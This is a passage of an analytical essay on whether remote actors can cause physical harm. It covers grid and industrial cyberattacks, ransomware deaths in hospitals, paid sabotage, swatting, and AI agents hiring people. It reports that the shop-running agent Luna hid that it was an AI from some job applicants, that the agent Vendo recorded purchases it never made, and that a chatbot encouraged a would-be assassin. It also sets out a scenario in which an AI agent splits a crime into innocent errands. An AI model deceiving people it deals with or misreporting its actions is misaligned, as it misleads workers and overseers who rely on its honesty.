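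A year later, attackers hit a transmission substation north of Kyiv with software that could operate the breakers automatically. The city lost about a fifth of the electricity it was using. Researchers at Dragos, an industrial security company, later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable protective equipment so that engineers would damage the grid as they restored power. That attempt failed, and the blackout was shorter than the first one. In 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over both blackouts and the NotPetya attack.

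Stuxnet is still the clearest case of software breaking machinery. The program made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant spin at harmful speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the time Stuxnet was active, but it continued enriching uranium. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have made the program, though neither has admitted it, and they reportedly tested it on centrifuges of the same type. The plant's control network had no Internet connection, so somebody had to get the program inside, and Dutch intelligence reportedly recruited an engineer to help. The attack therefore probably wasn't wholly remote, and it seems to have taken two governments to carry out.

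In June 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed attacks on three Iranian steel companies. It published what appeared to be security camera footage from one of them, Khouzestan Steel, showing workers leaving the area before molten steel spills from a machine and starts a fire. The group said it had taken care not to hurt anyone. Khouzestan's chief executive said the company had foiled the attack, and an Iranian news outlet reported that a power cut had idled the plant at the time. If the footage shows what it appears to, this is one of very few remote attacks to have broken large equipment. Many analysts link the group to Israel, but no outside investigator has published an account of how the group got in or whether it had help.

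The attack on the dam at Lake Risevatnet in Norway took far less skill. The dam's control panel was on the web behind a weak password, and someone used the panel to open a valve. For four hours on 7 April 2025, an extra 497 litres of water flowed out every second, about 7 million litres in total and nine times the volume of sewage that Boden spilled. But it was only water, and the extra flow was about 2.5% of the 20,000 litres a second that the river can carry. Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers.

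Poland had a more serious attack on 29 December 2025. Intruders who had been in the networks for months struck more than 30 wind and solar sites, a manufacturing company, and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. They erased or corrupted the software in an undisclosed number of control devices, some of which may need replacing. Electricity and heat kept flowing. Poland's computer emergency team concluded that stopping all the sites would not have affected the national grid because together they produced too little power. Ginter and colleagues left the attack off their list because, by their rules, it had no physical consequence.

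Polish officials described a larger target. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the attack was aimed at two heat and power plants, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*, and suggested that Russia's intelligence services may have been involved. His energy minister said the hackers started with large power plants and transmission networks, then moved to small producers. Dragos attributes the attack to a group it also links to the Ukrainian blackouts. If Dragos is right, a decade of experience didn't make it easy for the group to cause a blackout in another country. But the attackers may have had another aim, such as sending a warning. A winter failure at the heating plant would also have been much worse than anything in the 2025 list.

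### Stopping, damaging and controlling

The 2025 attacks that reached machinery did less harm than many that didn't. An intruder at the Norwegian dam's controls released extra water for four hours, while intruders in JLR's office network stopped its factories for five weeks. One reason is that the dam was easy to enter because it was small and poorly protected. Stopping a plant is also easier than manipulating its machinery, because the attacker doesn't need to understand the equipment, only to make the owner unable or unwilling to run it. Criminals do this dozens of times a year without specifically trying to. They can't easily control how long the stoppage lasts, because that depends on how soon the owner can recover.

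Damaging a machine takes more knowledge than stopping one. The Idaho National Laboratory showed that it is possible in a 2007 test, when it wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator with commands from a computer. But the researchers had the generator in front of them and knew exactly how it could fail. An outsider has to learn this about somebody else's equipment, then get past safeguards that may contain no software. Few cases are publicly known apart from Natanz and probably Khouzestan. A 2014 German government report described massive damage to a blast furnace after an intrusion, but it didn't name the plant. Most people with the necessary skills work for governments, which may have broken more machines than they admit. Governments may also hold back because wrecking another country's plant could start a war.

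Controlling a process is harder still, because the attacker has to keep it running as they want while people on site can interfere. The Ukrainian technicians ended the blackout by going to the breakers, and no intruder could stop them from a keyboard. Stuxnet kept working for months only because the operators didn't know it was there, and it used its control only to break equipment. No intruder in these cases used someone else's plant to make anything.

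The difficulty in controlling equipment remotely comes from needing authority over the site, not from distance. The mining company Rio Tinto runs iron ore mines and driverless trucks every day from an office in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. It can do this because it owns the mines and its staff there repair what breaks and follow instructions. An intruder has to steal that authority and loses it as soon as somebody on site notices. A computer-use agent that a company had put in charge of its plant would have that authority from the start.

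## Have remote attacks killed people?

The list of industrial attacks in 2025 records no injuries, but it leaves out hospitals, where a computer outage is most likely to kill someone. Hospital staff use computers to order blood tests, look at scans and monitor patients. When ransomware locks these systems, staff go back to paper and their work takes longer. During a 2022 attack on the hospital chain CommonSpirit Health, emergency nurses at a hospital in Washington state reportedly called 911 to say they were "drowning" in patients.

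### Why a death is hard to attribute

A remote attack on a hospital's computers harms people by delaying their care, and most of them were already ill. Suppose a man with a severe infection dies after an attack makes him wait five hours for a blood result that normally takes one. He might have lived if the result had come on time, or the infection might have killed him anyway. Doctors can estimate the odds, but they can't know for certain.

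A hospital that blames a death on delay may also be sued over it. An Alabama hospital was sued over a baby who was born there during a 2019 attack and later died. The suit, quoted in NCC Group's *Understanding the impact of ransomware on patient outcomes*, alleges that staff could not see the baby's heart tracing at the nurses' station. The hospital denied wrongdoing.

Investigators can examine one death closely, or researchers can compare death rates among thousands of patients. A comparison can reveal extra deaths without showing which patients would otherwise have lived.

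### The American hospital study

The main statistical estimate comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (2026), by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay of the University of Minnesota. They linked a database of ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the US government health insurance mainly for people over 65. The database contains 74 attacks between 2016 and 2021 that affected 163 hospitals, just under 4% of the country's general hospitals.

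Patient numbers at the attacked hospitals fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Ambulance arrivals fell by 26% and outpatient revenue from medical imaging by 44%, according to an earlier manuscript of the study by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay.

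Less care would not necessarily mean more deaths, because American hospitals often provide treatment that doesn't help. The manuscript cites research on heart patients admitted during national cardiology meetings, when many senior heart doctors are away. These patients received less intensive treatment but were no more likely to die.

Comparing patients admitted before and during an attack would be misleading, since a hospital that turns ambulances away ends up with a different mix of patients. The researchers therefore studied people who were already in a hospital bed when staff discovered the attack. These patients were sicker than average, because someone who stays three weeks is more likely to be there on any given day than someone who stays one night. To allow for this, the researchers made the same comparison at other hospitals on the same dates and subtracted the result:

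*effect of the attack = (death rate of patients in bed − death rate of patients already discharged) at attacked hospitals − the same difference at comparison hospitals*

The researchers compared the attacked hospitals with two other groups. One was similar hospitals in the same state but a different region, so that few would be taking diverted patients. The other was hospitals that were themselves attacked at least five weeks later. The method works if the attacked and comparison hospitals would have followed the same pattern without the attack. Nothing the researchers measured about a hospital in one week predicted an attack in the next, which supports that assumption.

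The table gives the extra deaths per 100 patients, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors:

| Version and attacks included | Compared with hospitals not attacked | Compared with hospitals attacked later |
|---|---|---|
| Published, all attacks | 1.27 (0.41 to 2.13) | 1.40 (0.52 to 2.28) |
| Published, without the two largest attacks | 1.15 (−0.03 to 2.33) | 1.26 (0.14 to 2.38) |
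| Earlier manuscript, all attacks | 0.77 | 1.2 |

By the published figures, one extra patient died for every 70 to 80 who were in hospital when an attack began. The abstract gives this as a 34–38% increase in deaths, but that is relative to the average death rate of about 3.7%, and these patients normally have a higher rate. In the appendix to the published study, Neprash and colleagues show that at comparison hospitals, the rate for such patients was 2 to 3 percentage points higher than for patients who had already gone home. Relative to their own usual risk, the increase is probably between 20% and 25%.

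SecureWorld (2024) reported an estimate, in circulation since 2023, that the attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients in six years. This estimate matches the smaller effects in the manuscript and implies that about 5,500 patients were in hospital when the attacks began. For the same number of patients, the published effects would mean 70 to 77 deaths, with a statistical margin of about 20 to 125. All these figures leave out younger patients with other insurance, people whose ambulances went elsewhere, and anyone who died months later because of a late diagnosis.

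The evidence that the attacks caused the extra deaths is fairly good, though it rests on one research team's work. The effect was larger where the disruption was worse. For the 31 attacks that news reports linked to diverted ambulances or delayed care, the manuscript reports 1.28 to 1.87 extra deaths per 100 patients. Among Black patients it reports 2.20 to 2.27, perhaps because hospitals under strain treat them worse, as some earlier research suggests. But the manuscript's main result with the first comparison group fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.07). The published version used a more closely matched group and reports a larger effect.

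The manuscript also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. The attacks may have hastened some deaths by only a few weeks, or prevented some dying patients from leaving hospital for a hospice. A real increase could also be hard to detect over the longer period because more people die of other causes in that time.

### Other hospitals and other attacks

Most patients whom an attacked hospital could not treat seem to have gone to neighbouring hospitals. Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among people already in those hospitals. For hospitals in the same region, the estimate was 0.13 extra deaths per 100 patients, with a range that includes zero.

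In 2021, ransomware disrupted a group of San Diego hospitals for about a month. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, the most detailed study of the effects on neighbouring hospitals, examined two nearby emergency departments. They saw about 15% more patients and more stroke cases, but stroke patients did not wait significantly longer for a scan or treatment, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Scripps ransomware post-mortem reveals significant ripple effects for nearby hospitals*.

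The cardiac arrest figures from the same two hospitals are more worrying. Among people whose hearts had stopped before they arrived, 2 of 5 (40%) survived with good brain function before the attack, 1 of 22 (4.5%) during it, and 7 of 17 (41%) afterward. A few unusual patients could account for much of the fall, and there were many more cardiac arrests than usual in the month of the attack.

In *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024), Abouk and Powell studied attacks across California. Emergency visits at nearby hospitals rose by as much as 7.1% in the third week, but admissions did not change significantly, according to *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware*. Abouk and Powell did not examine whether the attacks harmed patients.

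British research gives conflicting results on whether deaths rose because of WannaCry, self-spreading ransomware that infected many National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in May 2017. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients per day, but found no increase in deaths. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a study of how hospitals share records, found that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a higher mortality index for 2017. A disruption of about a week could hardly raise a whole year's deaths that much. More likely, the affected hospitals already differed from the others, for example in the age of their equipment.

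An attack may also do harm after the intruder has gone. Researchers at Vanderbilt University studied more than 3,000 American hospitals, about a tenth of which had suffered a data breach. At the breached hospitals, as many as 36 more people died per 10,000 heart attacks each year, according to Krebs on Security (2019). The researchers suspected that new security measures had slowed the staff. But the official list of breaches includes misplaced laptops and employees looking at records without permission, so the finding is weak evidence about remote attacks.

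No independent team appears to have repeated the Minnesota estimate with attacks since 2021, though there have been many. Van Alstin, in *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022*, reports a count based on news stories and announcements, and notes that hospitals don't report every such incident to the federal government. In July 2026, Neprash's group announced $2.4 million in federal funding to study the long-term effects of ransomware attacks on rural hospitals and those that serve many poor patients (McDill, 2026, *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*).

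### Düsseldorf and London

In September 2020, ransomware struck the University Hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, which could not accept a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. The ambulance took her to Wuppertal, 32 kilometres away, and she died shortly after arriving, according to CCDCOE's *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*. Prosecutors opened a negligent homicide investigation, and news outlets around the world reported that hers might be the first death from a cyberattack.

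Two months later, the chief public prosecutor in Cologne, Markus Hartmann, concluded that she would have died whichever hospital had admitted her. His investigators had consulted doctors, ordered an autopsy and reconstructed the events minute by minute. "The delay was of no relevance to the final outcome," he told the journalist William Ralston. Pressman (2020), in *Fact check*, noted that Microsoft had cited the death in a blog post about cyberattacks days before his column. The case still appears in lists of people killed by hackers, although the attack delayed a dying patient's care without changing the outcome.

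The London case is stronger. On 3 June 2024 ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that analyses blood and other samples for hospitals in south-east London. The hospitals' own networks still worked, but the hospitals lost most of their laboratory capacity. The attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, and Synnovis did not fully restore its services until December, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025).

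A year after the attack, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that one of its patients had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found that several factors contributed to the death, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack, according to the statement quoted by Patient Safety Learning. The trust did not name the other factors publicly. ICT&health's *What did the NHS learn after a cyberattack killed a patient?* (2026) calls it the first case in Britain in which officials acknowledged a link between ransomware and a death.

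That headline overstates the finding. The trust concluded that the delay contributed to the death, not that the patient would have lived without it. Patient safety investigators look for what a hospital can improve, whereas Hartmann had to decide whether he could hold somebody criminally responsible. The London case might not have met his standard either. Still, the Synnovis attack is better evidence than the Düsseldorf one because the people who reviewed the patient's care concluded that the delay contributed.

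### How this compares with physical attacks

The estimated deaths come to roughly one Medicare patient for each of the 74 American attacks. In Nice in 2016, one man drove a truck into a crowd and killed 86 people. The truck bomb in Oklahoma City in 1995 killed 168. Either of these two attacks may have killed more people than ransomware did in six years among the patients in the Minnesota study.

But the ransomware gangs wanted money, so their record is a poor guide to what someone trying to kill patients could do. There were also other hospitals nearby that could take many of the patients. More people might die if an attack affected every hospital in an area, or the only one.

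### Killing someone through a machine

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which a remote intruder killed someone by taking control of equipment. The most alarming known attempt was at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, where intruders got into the controllers that shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous. Disabling those controllers could have led to an explosion or a release of toxic gas. The intruders triggered a shutdown, apparently by mistake, and engineers found the intruders' software. American prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian government research institute.

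At least one attack on equipment has injured people, but the attacker had to be nearby. In 2008 a 14-year-old in Łódź, Poland, used a modified television remote control to switch tram tracks, derailing four trams and injuring 12 people. Medical implants have had similar weaknesses. In 2017 Abbott offered a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States because someone nearby with the right radio equipment could have changed their settings. American regulators knew of no patient harmed that way.

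People acting remotely have caused deaths through other people, for instance by making a false emergency call that sent armed police to a stranger's house. Governments also kill remotely with machines, but they use weapons they own or have put in place beforehand. A drone pilot can fire a missile from another continent because an air force supplied the aircraft and a ground crew armed it. In 2024 Israel detonated thousands of pagers carried by members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, after hiding explosives inside them during manufacture. In 2020 an Israeli operator more than 1,000 miles away reportedly used a remote-controlled machine gun to kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, an Iranian nuclear scientist. Agents had smuggled the gun into Iran in pieces, mounted it on a pickup truck and parked it beside the road Fakhrizadeh would take.

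## Can a remote actor get strangers to do physical tasks?

Israel reportedly needed agents in Iran even to kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh by remote control. A government can train and send agents, but someone with only a keyboard and screen must find helpers, usually among strangers, and give them a reason to act.

Strangers who do physical tasks for a remote actor usually do them for money, as laptop hosts and money mules do. Others help because the actor has deceived or frightened them, or because they already believe in the actor's cause. Police officers and firefighters respond to emergency calls, so a false alarm can get them to act without being recruited.

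### The fire in Leyton

On the night of 20 March 2024, a group of young men set fire to two warehouses in Leyton, east London. The companies there sent goods to Ukraine, including satellite equipment and humanitarian aid. The judge in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation under the Kremlin's direct control, had commissioned the attack through the messaging app Telegram. "Physically no borders were crossed," she said, and no Russian risked arrest.

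Dylan Earl, a drug dealer in Leicester, had joined a pro-Wagner chat channel nine months earlier and soon began talking to two anonymous accounts. He offered the job to Jake Reeves, a contact in south London, who recruited a friend, Nii Mensah. Mensah brought in two more men, one of whom found a driver he knew through his mother. The handlers had to recruit only one stranger, because Earl and the others used their own contacts.

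Mensah streamed the fire live to Earl, who had not gone to London. The fire caused about £1.3 million of damage and required sixty firefighters. Nobody was hurt, but a lorry driver was in his cab beside the warehouse, and there were flats five metres from its wall.

The handlers thought the men had done the job clumsily and apparently refused to pay the full fee. LBC, a British radio station, reported that the court heard the arsonists were "amateurs" who never received the money they had been promised. One handler told Earl to get the time and place of the next fire approved in advance.

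The next targets were a wine shop and a restaurant in Mayfair, both owned by a Russian dissident, Yevgeny Chichvarkin. Earl also discussed kidnapping him. Police arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the fire, and the Mayfair attacks never took place. Earl received a 17-year sentence and Reeves a 12-year sentence, according to Tobin, reporting for Reuters.

### How often paid sabotage succeeds

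The London fire is one of 151 Russian-sponsored attacks and plots in Europe since February 2022, according to the newest count, *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026). The report, by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, identifies 172 perpetrators. About 95% were ordinary citizens with no formal connection to Russian intelligence, and nearly all of them acted at least partly for money.

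The pay is often low. Around half the perpetrators travelled to the target country for the job, and most of these received a few hundred euros. Recruiters often began with a simple task for a small fee, then raised the difficulty and the pay. According to Fosse 107, research by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, describes a similar "gig economy of sabotage" that recruits through Telegram and gaming sites.

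The institute doesn't report in its update how many of the 151 attempts failed. An earlier count covered 110 incidents up to July 2025. According to DW, the German broadcaster, the perpetrators carried out 89 of them and the authorities foiled 21, or 19%. The researchers thought the real number of foiled plots was significantly higher, because intelligence services don't always announce them. An attack counted as carried out may also have failed. In September 2024, a network run by Russian military intelligence sent two pairs of men to burn equipment at a Lithuanian manufacturer, and the second pair could not get it to light.

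Successful attacks are missing from the count too. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, but ICCT attributes only 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years, because investigators rarely find out who was responsible. Some of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia. The true success rate could therefore be well above or below 81%.

Many of the recruitments were not wholly remote either. Some people recruited their friends, as in London. Some Ukrainian refugees heard from people they had known before the war, other operations began in prisons, and one group of Serbs reportedly trained together in Serbia before travelling to France and Germany. About 90% of the perpetrators worked with at least one other person. The count is good evidence that Russia can get people to commit sabotage for small sums, but it doesn't show how often a stranger could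 persuade them through messages alone.

Handlers sometimes deceive recruits about whose cause they are serving. After one man tried and failed to set fire to a house, handlers offered a reward in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived there. In Britain, operators of Russian-backed channels posed as right-wing extremists and offered £2,500 for burning a police vehicle and £100 for a video of vandalism against a mosque. Vandals later defaced several Islamic sites in London.

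A remote organiser may benefit even when recruits do the job badly. Kinga Redlowska, a co-author of the RUSI research, says in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that even failed attacks create fear and use up security resources. This makes sabotage unusually well suited to unreliable strangers, whereas someone who hired the same men to build a warehouse would gain nothing from bad work.

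### Calls that send the police

Alan Filion, a California teenager, made more than 375 hoax and threatening calls between August 2022 and January 2024, most of them when he was 16, according to the US Justice Department. He claimed that he had planted bombs or was about to commit a mass shooting at schools, places of worship and private homes across the country. The practice is called swatting, after the heavily armed SWAT teams that may respond. He did it partly for fun and partly as a business, advertising on Telegram and charging less than $100 a call.

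Filion made more than 20 calls a month on average. Each could empty a school or bring armed officers to a stranger's door, and he needed no accomplice there. Vice reported in 2023 that the account behind many of the calls used a computer-generated voice. Police arrested him in January 2024, and a year later a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

A hoax call to police has led to a death. In December 2017 Tyler Barriss, who was in Los Angeles, told police in Wichita, Kansas, that he had shot his father and was holding his family hostage. A video game player who was angry with another player had recruited him to make the call, but the address was out of date. Andrew Finch, who had no part in the quarrel, came to the door and an officer shot him dead. Barriss was sentenced to 20 years in prison.

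Police cannot easily ignore hoax emergency calls, because the next call may be real. But the caller can't control what officers do when they arrive, and the officers leave once they see that nothing is wrong. A false alarm can disrupt a place for a few hours or put someone in danger, but it can't get the police to do a week's work for the caller.

### Frightened and deceived helpers

In December 2024 dozens of people in Russia, many of them pensioners, attacked banks, post offices and police vehicles with fireworks or fire. Many told police that callers posing as bank staff or security officers had instructed them to do it. Often the callers had already cheated them out of their savings and promised to return the money, or said the attack would help catch criminals. Russian authorities blamed callers in Ukraine. Most of the damage was minor, and police caught many of the attackers on the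 spot.

These people did not want to commit sabotage and received no pay. The callers first built up the victim's fear or hope, sometimes over days, and kept in touch while the victim acted. This is slow, but an AI agent that can hold a convincing phone conversation could do it with many people at once.

A deceived helper may also be harmed. In Ohio in 2024, scammers threatened an 81-year-old man by phone and demanded money, then sent an Uber driver to collect a package from his house. The driver, Lo-Letha Hall, thought it was an ordinary delivery. The man mistook her for one of the scammers and fatally shot her.

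### Attackers guided from abroad

Members of Islamic State, the jihadist group that held much of Syria and Iraq in the mid-2010s, used messaging apps to coach sympathisers in the West, helping them choose targets and encouraging them to go through with attacks. Alexander Meleagrou-Hitchens and Seamus Hughes counted the American cases in a 2017 article for the journal CTC Sentinel. At least eight (21%) of the 38 plots and attacks inspired by the group in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017 involved contact with one of these coaches.

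The guided plots did less harm than the unguided ones. In the best known, in May 2015, two gunmen attacked an exhibition of cartoons of Muhammad in Garland, Texas. One of them had been in touch with Junaid Hussain, a British hacker in Syria. They wounded a security guard before police killed them. None of the eight plots is known to have killed any of its intended victims. Over the same three years, attackers with no known guide killed 14 people in San Bernardino and 49 in Orlando.

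Eight plots are too few to prove that guidance makes an attack less likely to succeed. People who look for a guide may already be less capable, and the police can find their messages. In Europe, guided attackers did kill. In July 2016, two 19-year-olds murdered an elderly priest in his church near Rouen, only days after they had met through Telegram. They had been in contact with Rachid Kassim, a French member of Islamic State in Syria.

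The guides mostly worked with people who already supported the group. They could offer encouragement and advice, but had more trouble supplying skill or materials. In 2017, two brothers in Sydney planned to put a bomb on an airliner. Islamic State organisers communicated with them by phone, but also had to post them parts for the bomb from Turkey. The plot still failed at the airport, reportedly because the bag was too heavy.

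A chatbot has played a smaller version of the guide's role. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told an AI companion called Sarai that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. It replied "I'm impressed" and later assured him that he could do it. Police arrested him on royal grounds, where he was carrying a crossbow. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal analysis of AI agents that hire people, reports that the judge found the encouragement was part of the reason he acted. But the plan was Chail's, and Sarai had no means of paying or recruiting anyone.

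### AI agents as employers: RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets an AI agent search for workers, post a task and pay for it. Semafor describes an agent that, while helping to run a convention, noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), the first systematic study of the site, covers all 303 tasks on public view on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through channels meant for software, including 47 through a connection designed for AI agents. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, which would be hard to do by hand. But people can use the software channels too, and bots can post through the ordinary website, so the number of tasks that AI agents came up with on their own is unknown.

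The workers had no reliable way to tell who was hiring them. The site labelled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that came from software.

Both researchers read every task separately and marked those that raised a security concern. They disagreed on only 24. Their agreement scored 0.86 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. They then sorted the worrying tasks into six classes:

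| Class of abuse | Tasks | Typical pay per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts | 8 | $13 | Open email accounts in bulk |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews as someone else |
| Reconnaissance | 12 | $10 | Take photographs with location data |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account |
| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Assist with one-time passwords |
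| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Register at a cryptocurrency exchange |

These add up to 35 tasks, or 12% of the total, though the paper elsewhere gives 51 abusive tasks. The label "reconnaissance" also makes some of the tasks in that category sound more alarming than they are. Seven of the twelve came from an automated system that asked people to phone an organisation, a public library in the example given, and check facts such as its opening hours. Another, more worrying task was to find a named individual in San Francisco and approach them in person.

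About 92% of the tasks could be done remotely, although the site advertises access to human bodies. Mehta and Deshkumar report that 14 tasks required someone to be in a particular place, but their percentages imply about 25. In one of these, an agent asked for someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink.

The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, but very few of them got any work. The 303 tasks offered 12,049 places, because many needed hundreds of people to do the same thing. According to the study, 0.8% of the places were filled, or about 100. Another passage in the study implies that 295 were filled, which is still only one for every 1,800 people who had signed up. Semafor's figure of more than 11,000 job ads probably counts places rather than tasks, because the site's homepage was advertising 12,049 "bounties" when the researchers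 found 303 tasks.

The site had plenty of willing people but lacked employers who followed through. The tasks had attracted at least 29,953 applications, roughly 100 for every place filled even on the higher count. A task that offered to pay for fraudulent accounts attracted 87 applications. Of 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 had no record of a hired worker. One of the researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as it required and sent proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

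A simple filter of seven rules would have caught much of the abuse. The rules, such as checking for requests to move the conversation to another app, flagged 52 tasks with only one false alarm. But the researchers wrote them after reading the tasks, and a careful criminal would word an advertisement differently.

### Andon Market

An AI agent has also hired people for steady work. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired staff after interviewing them by phone. It watches the shop through security cameras. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026.

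Luna, an AI, hired people it had interviewed by phone, and they turned up for work. Lichtenberg (2026) counted two full-time hires in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, while Pirate Wires counted three hires, including a man who had worked there part-time from the start. Luna did not tell some applicants that it was an AI when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, daily.dev's summary of the company's own account.

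But Luna could not have done it without Andon Labs, which holds the lease, legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. A clerk told Axios that the shop's backers would cover rent and operations for three years (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*). The applicants were therefore accepting an ordinary job from a real company, which is much easier to agree to than a job from an anonymous program.

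Luna has made mistakes that a human manager probably would not, such as ordering too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). In August the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) explains in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna had given warnings and arranged training, but it recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

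By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. When he tried to buy a can of Olipop, a soft drink, Luna told him the shop didn't sell lollipops.

The clerk, Felix, told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store" while Luna, the AI agent, worked through a checklist. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. When it sends him to the back room, he sometimes stays where he is because leaving would put the shop out of his sight, with nobody else to watch it. He still calls Luna a decent manager. His common sense makes up for its errors, so the shop is as much evidence of his abilities as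 of the agent's.

Andon Labs has had better results with simpler businesses. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg in June that he didn't think people could run a vending machine much better than an AI does. A café in Stockholm, also managed by an agent, passed a labour inspection. But when about 25 Fortune journalists sent another agent, Vendo, dozens of orders at once, it recorded purchases it had never made and bought everything the night before the deadline. Vendo also refused their requests for firearms and marijuana, even when one journalist supported a request with a forged letter. A criminal who wanted an agent to hire people would first have to find one that didn't refuse.

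Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was no longer among the strongest models by late 2026, so newer models may already avoid some of Luna's mistakes. In September Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a version of its software that lets other people hand a business over to AI agents. Pion should eventually provide evidence from more than a few shops.

### Can a crime be divided into innocent errands?

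Everyone at Andon Market knows what the shop is for, but Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, is more concerned about people who don't know what they are working on. An agent could divide a crime into small jobs and give each to a different person. In one of his examples, strangers unknowingly prepare a terrorist attack. One buys supplies, another rents storage space and a third buys tickets to a sports event, and each job is legal and looks harmless.

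English law calls such a helper an innocent agent. If a man tricks someone into delivering poison, he is guilty and the person who delivered it is not. Krook worries that an AI in the man's place cannot be guilty of anything, because the law does not treat it as a person. If its user never intended a crime and its developer did not foresee one, there may be nobody to punish. He examines the liability of the user, the AI, the developer and the hired person in each of five scenarios. Among these 20 cases, he finds only one of clear liability, a user who deliberately orders a crime.

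The errands in his example are plausible. People already deliver parcels, take photographs and wait in queues for strangers without asking why, and the driver in Ohio had no reason to suspect the package she went to collect. But his list of errands ends with the tickets, and somebody would still have to carry out the attack, which that person could hardly mistake for an errand.

Earl hid the purpose of the Leyton fire from Reeves, Mensah and the others, who learned only afterwards that the target was connected to Ukraine, but he could not hide that they were burning down a building. The Central Criminal Court held that the terrorist connection made their offence more serious even though they had not known about it. The judge compared them to a burglar who steals a locked case for a client without asking what is inside, and so takes the risk that it contains medicine for a dying patient. Krook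 likewise accepts that someone who deliberately avoids asking questions may be guilty.

Even the final act can occasionally look innocent to the person doing it. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Kuala Lumpur, and he died soon after. They said they thought it was a prank for a television show, and Malaysian prosecutors eventually dropped the murder charges against both. But North Korean agents had met the women in person and paid them for earlier pranks, and some of the agents were at the airport that day. Nobody is known to have arranged a similar attack entirely online.

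Fraud is easier to divide among workers than violence, because it may involve no single act that is plainly harmful. Krook imagines an agent that is told to make a lot of money and sets up a pyramid scheme, hiring people to register the company and organise its meetings. Each could do honest-looking work for weeks, though they would probably become suspicious when investors began asking for their money back.

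Skilled work is harder to split into small paid tasks, because someone has to fit the pieces together. Timothy Lee argues that skilled recruits will also work out what they are building, and nothing in these cases contradicts him. The people whom remote handlers recruited mostly set fires, took photographs or painted slogans, and none of them built anything complicated.

The handler can't be sure the work will be done, which is presumably why Mensah filmed the fire, and the worker can't be sure of being paid. An AI agent with real money could gain an advantage just by paying on time. It would still have to judge from photographs and messages whether the job was finished, and Luna could not reliably tell an electrical cover from a coaster.

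People grow more suspicious as the job gets bigger, but they don't always refuse. Reeves agreed to help with the Mayfair plot after learning who was behind it, and he boasted about it to a friend. Earl also tried to recruit Ashton Evans, a cocaine customer in Wales. Earl couldn't present the attack as an errand, so he told Evans about the shop, the homes above it and the intelligence agencies that would come looking for them. Evans said he didn't want anyone hurt, but agreed to arrange it for £25,000. He later told police that he had only pretended to go along with Earl to get a refund on some bad drugs.

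## What have AI agents done through computers so far?

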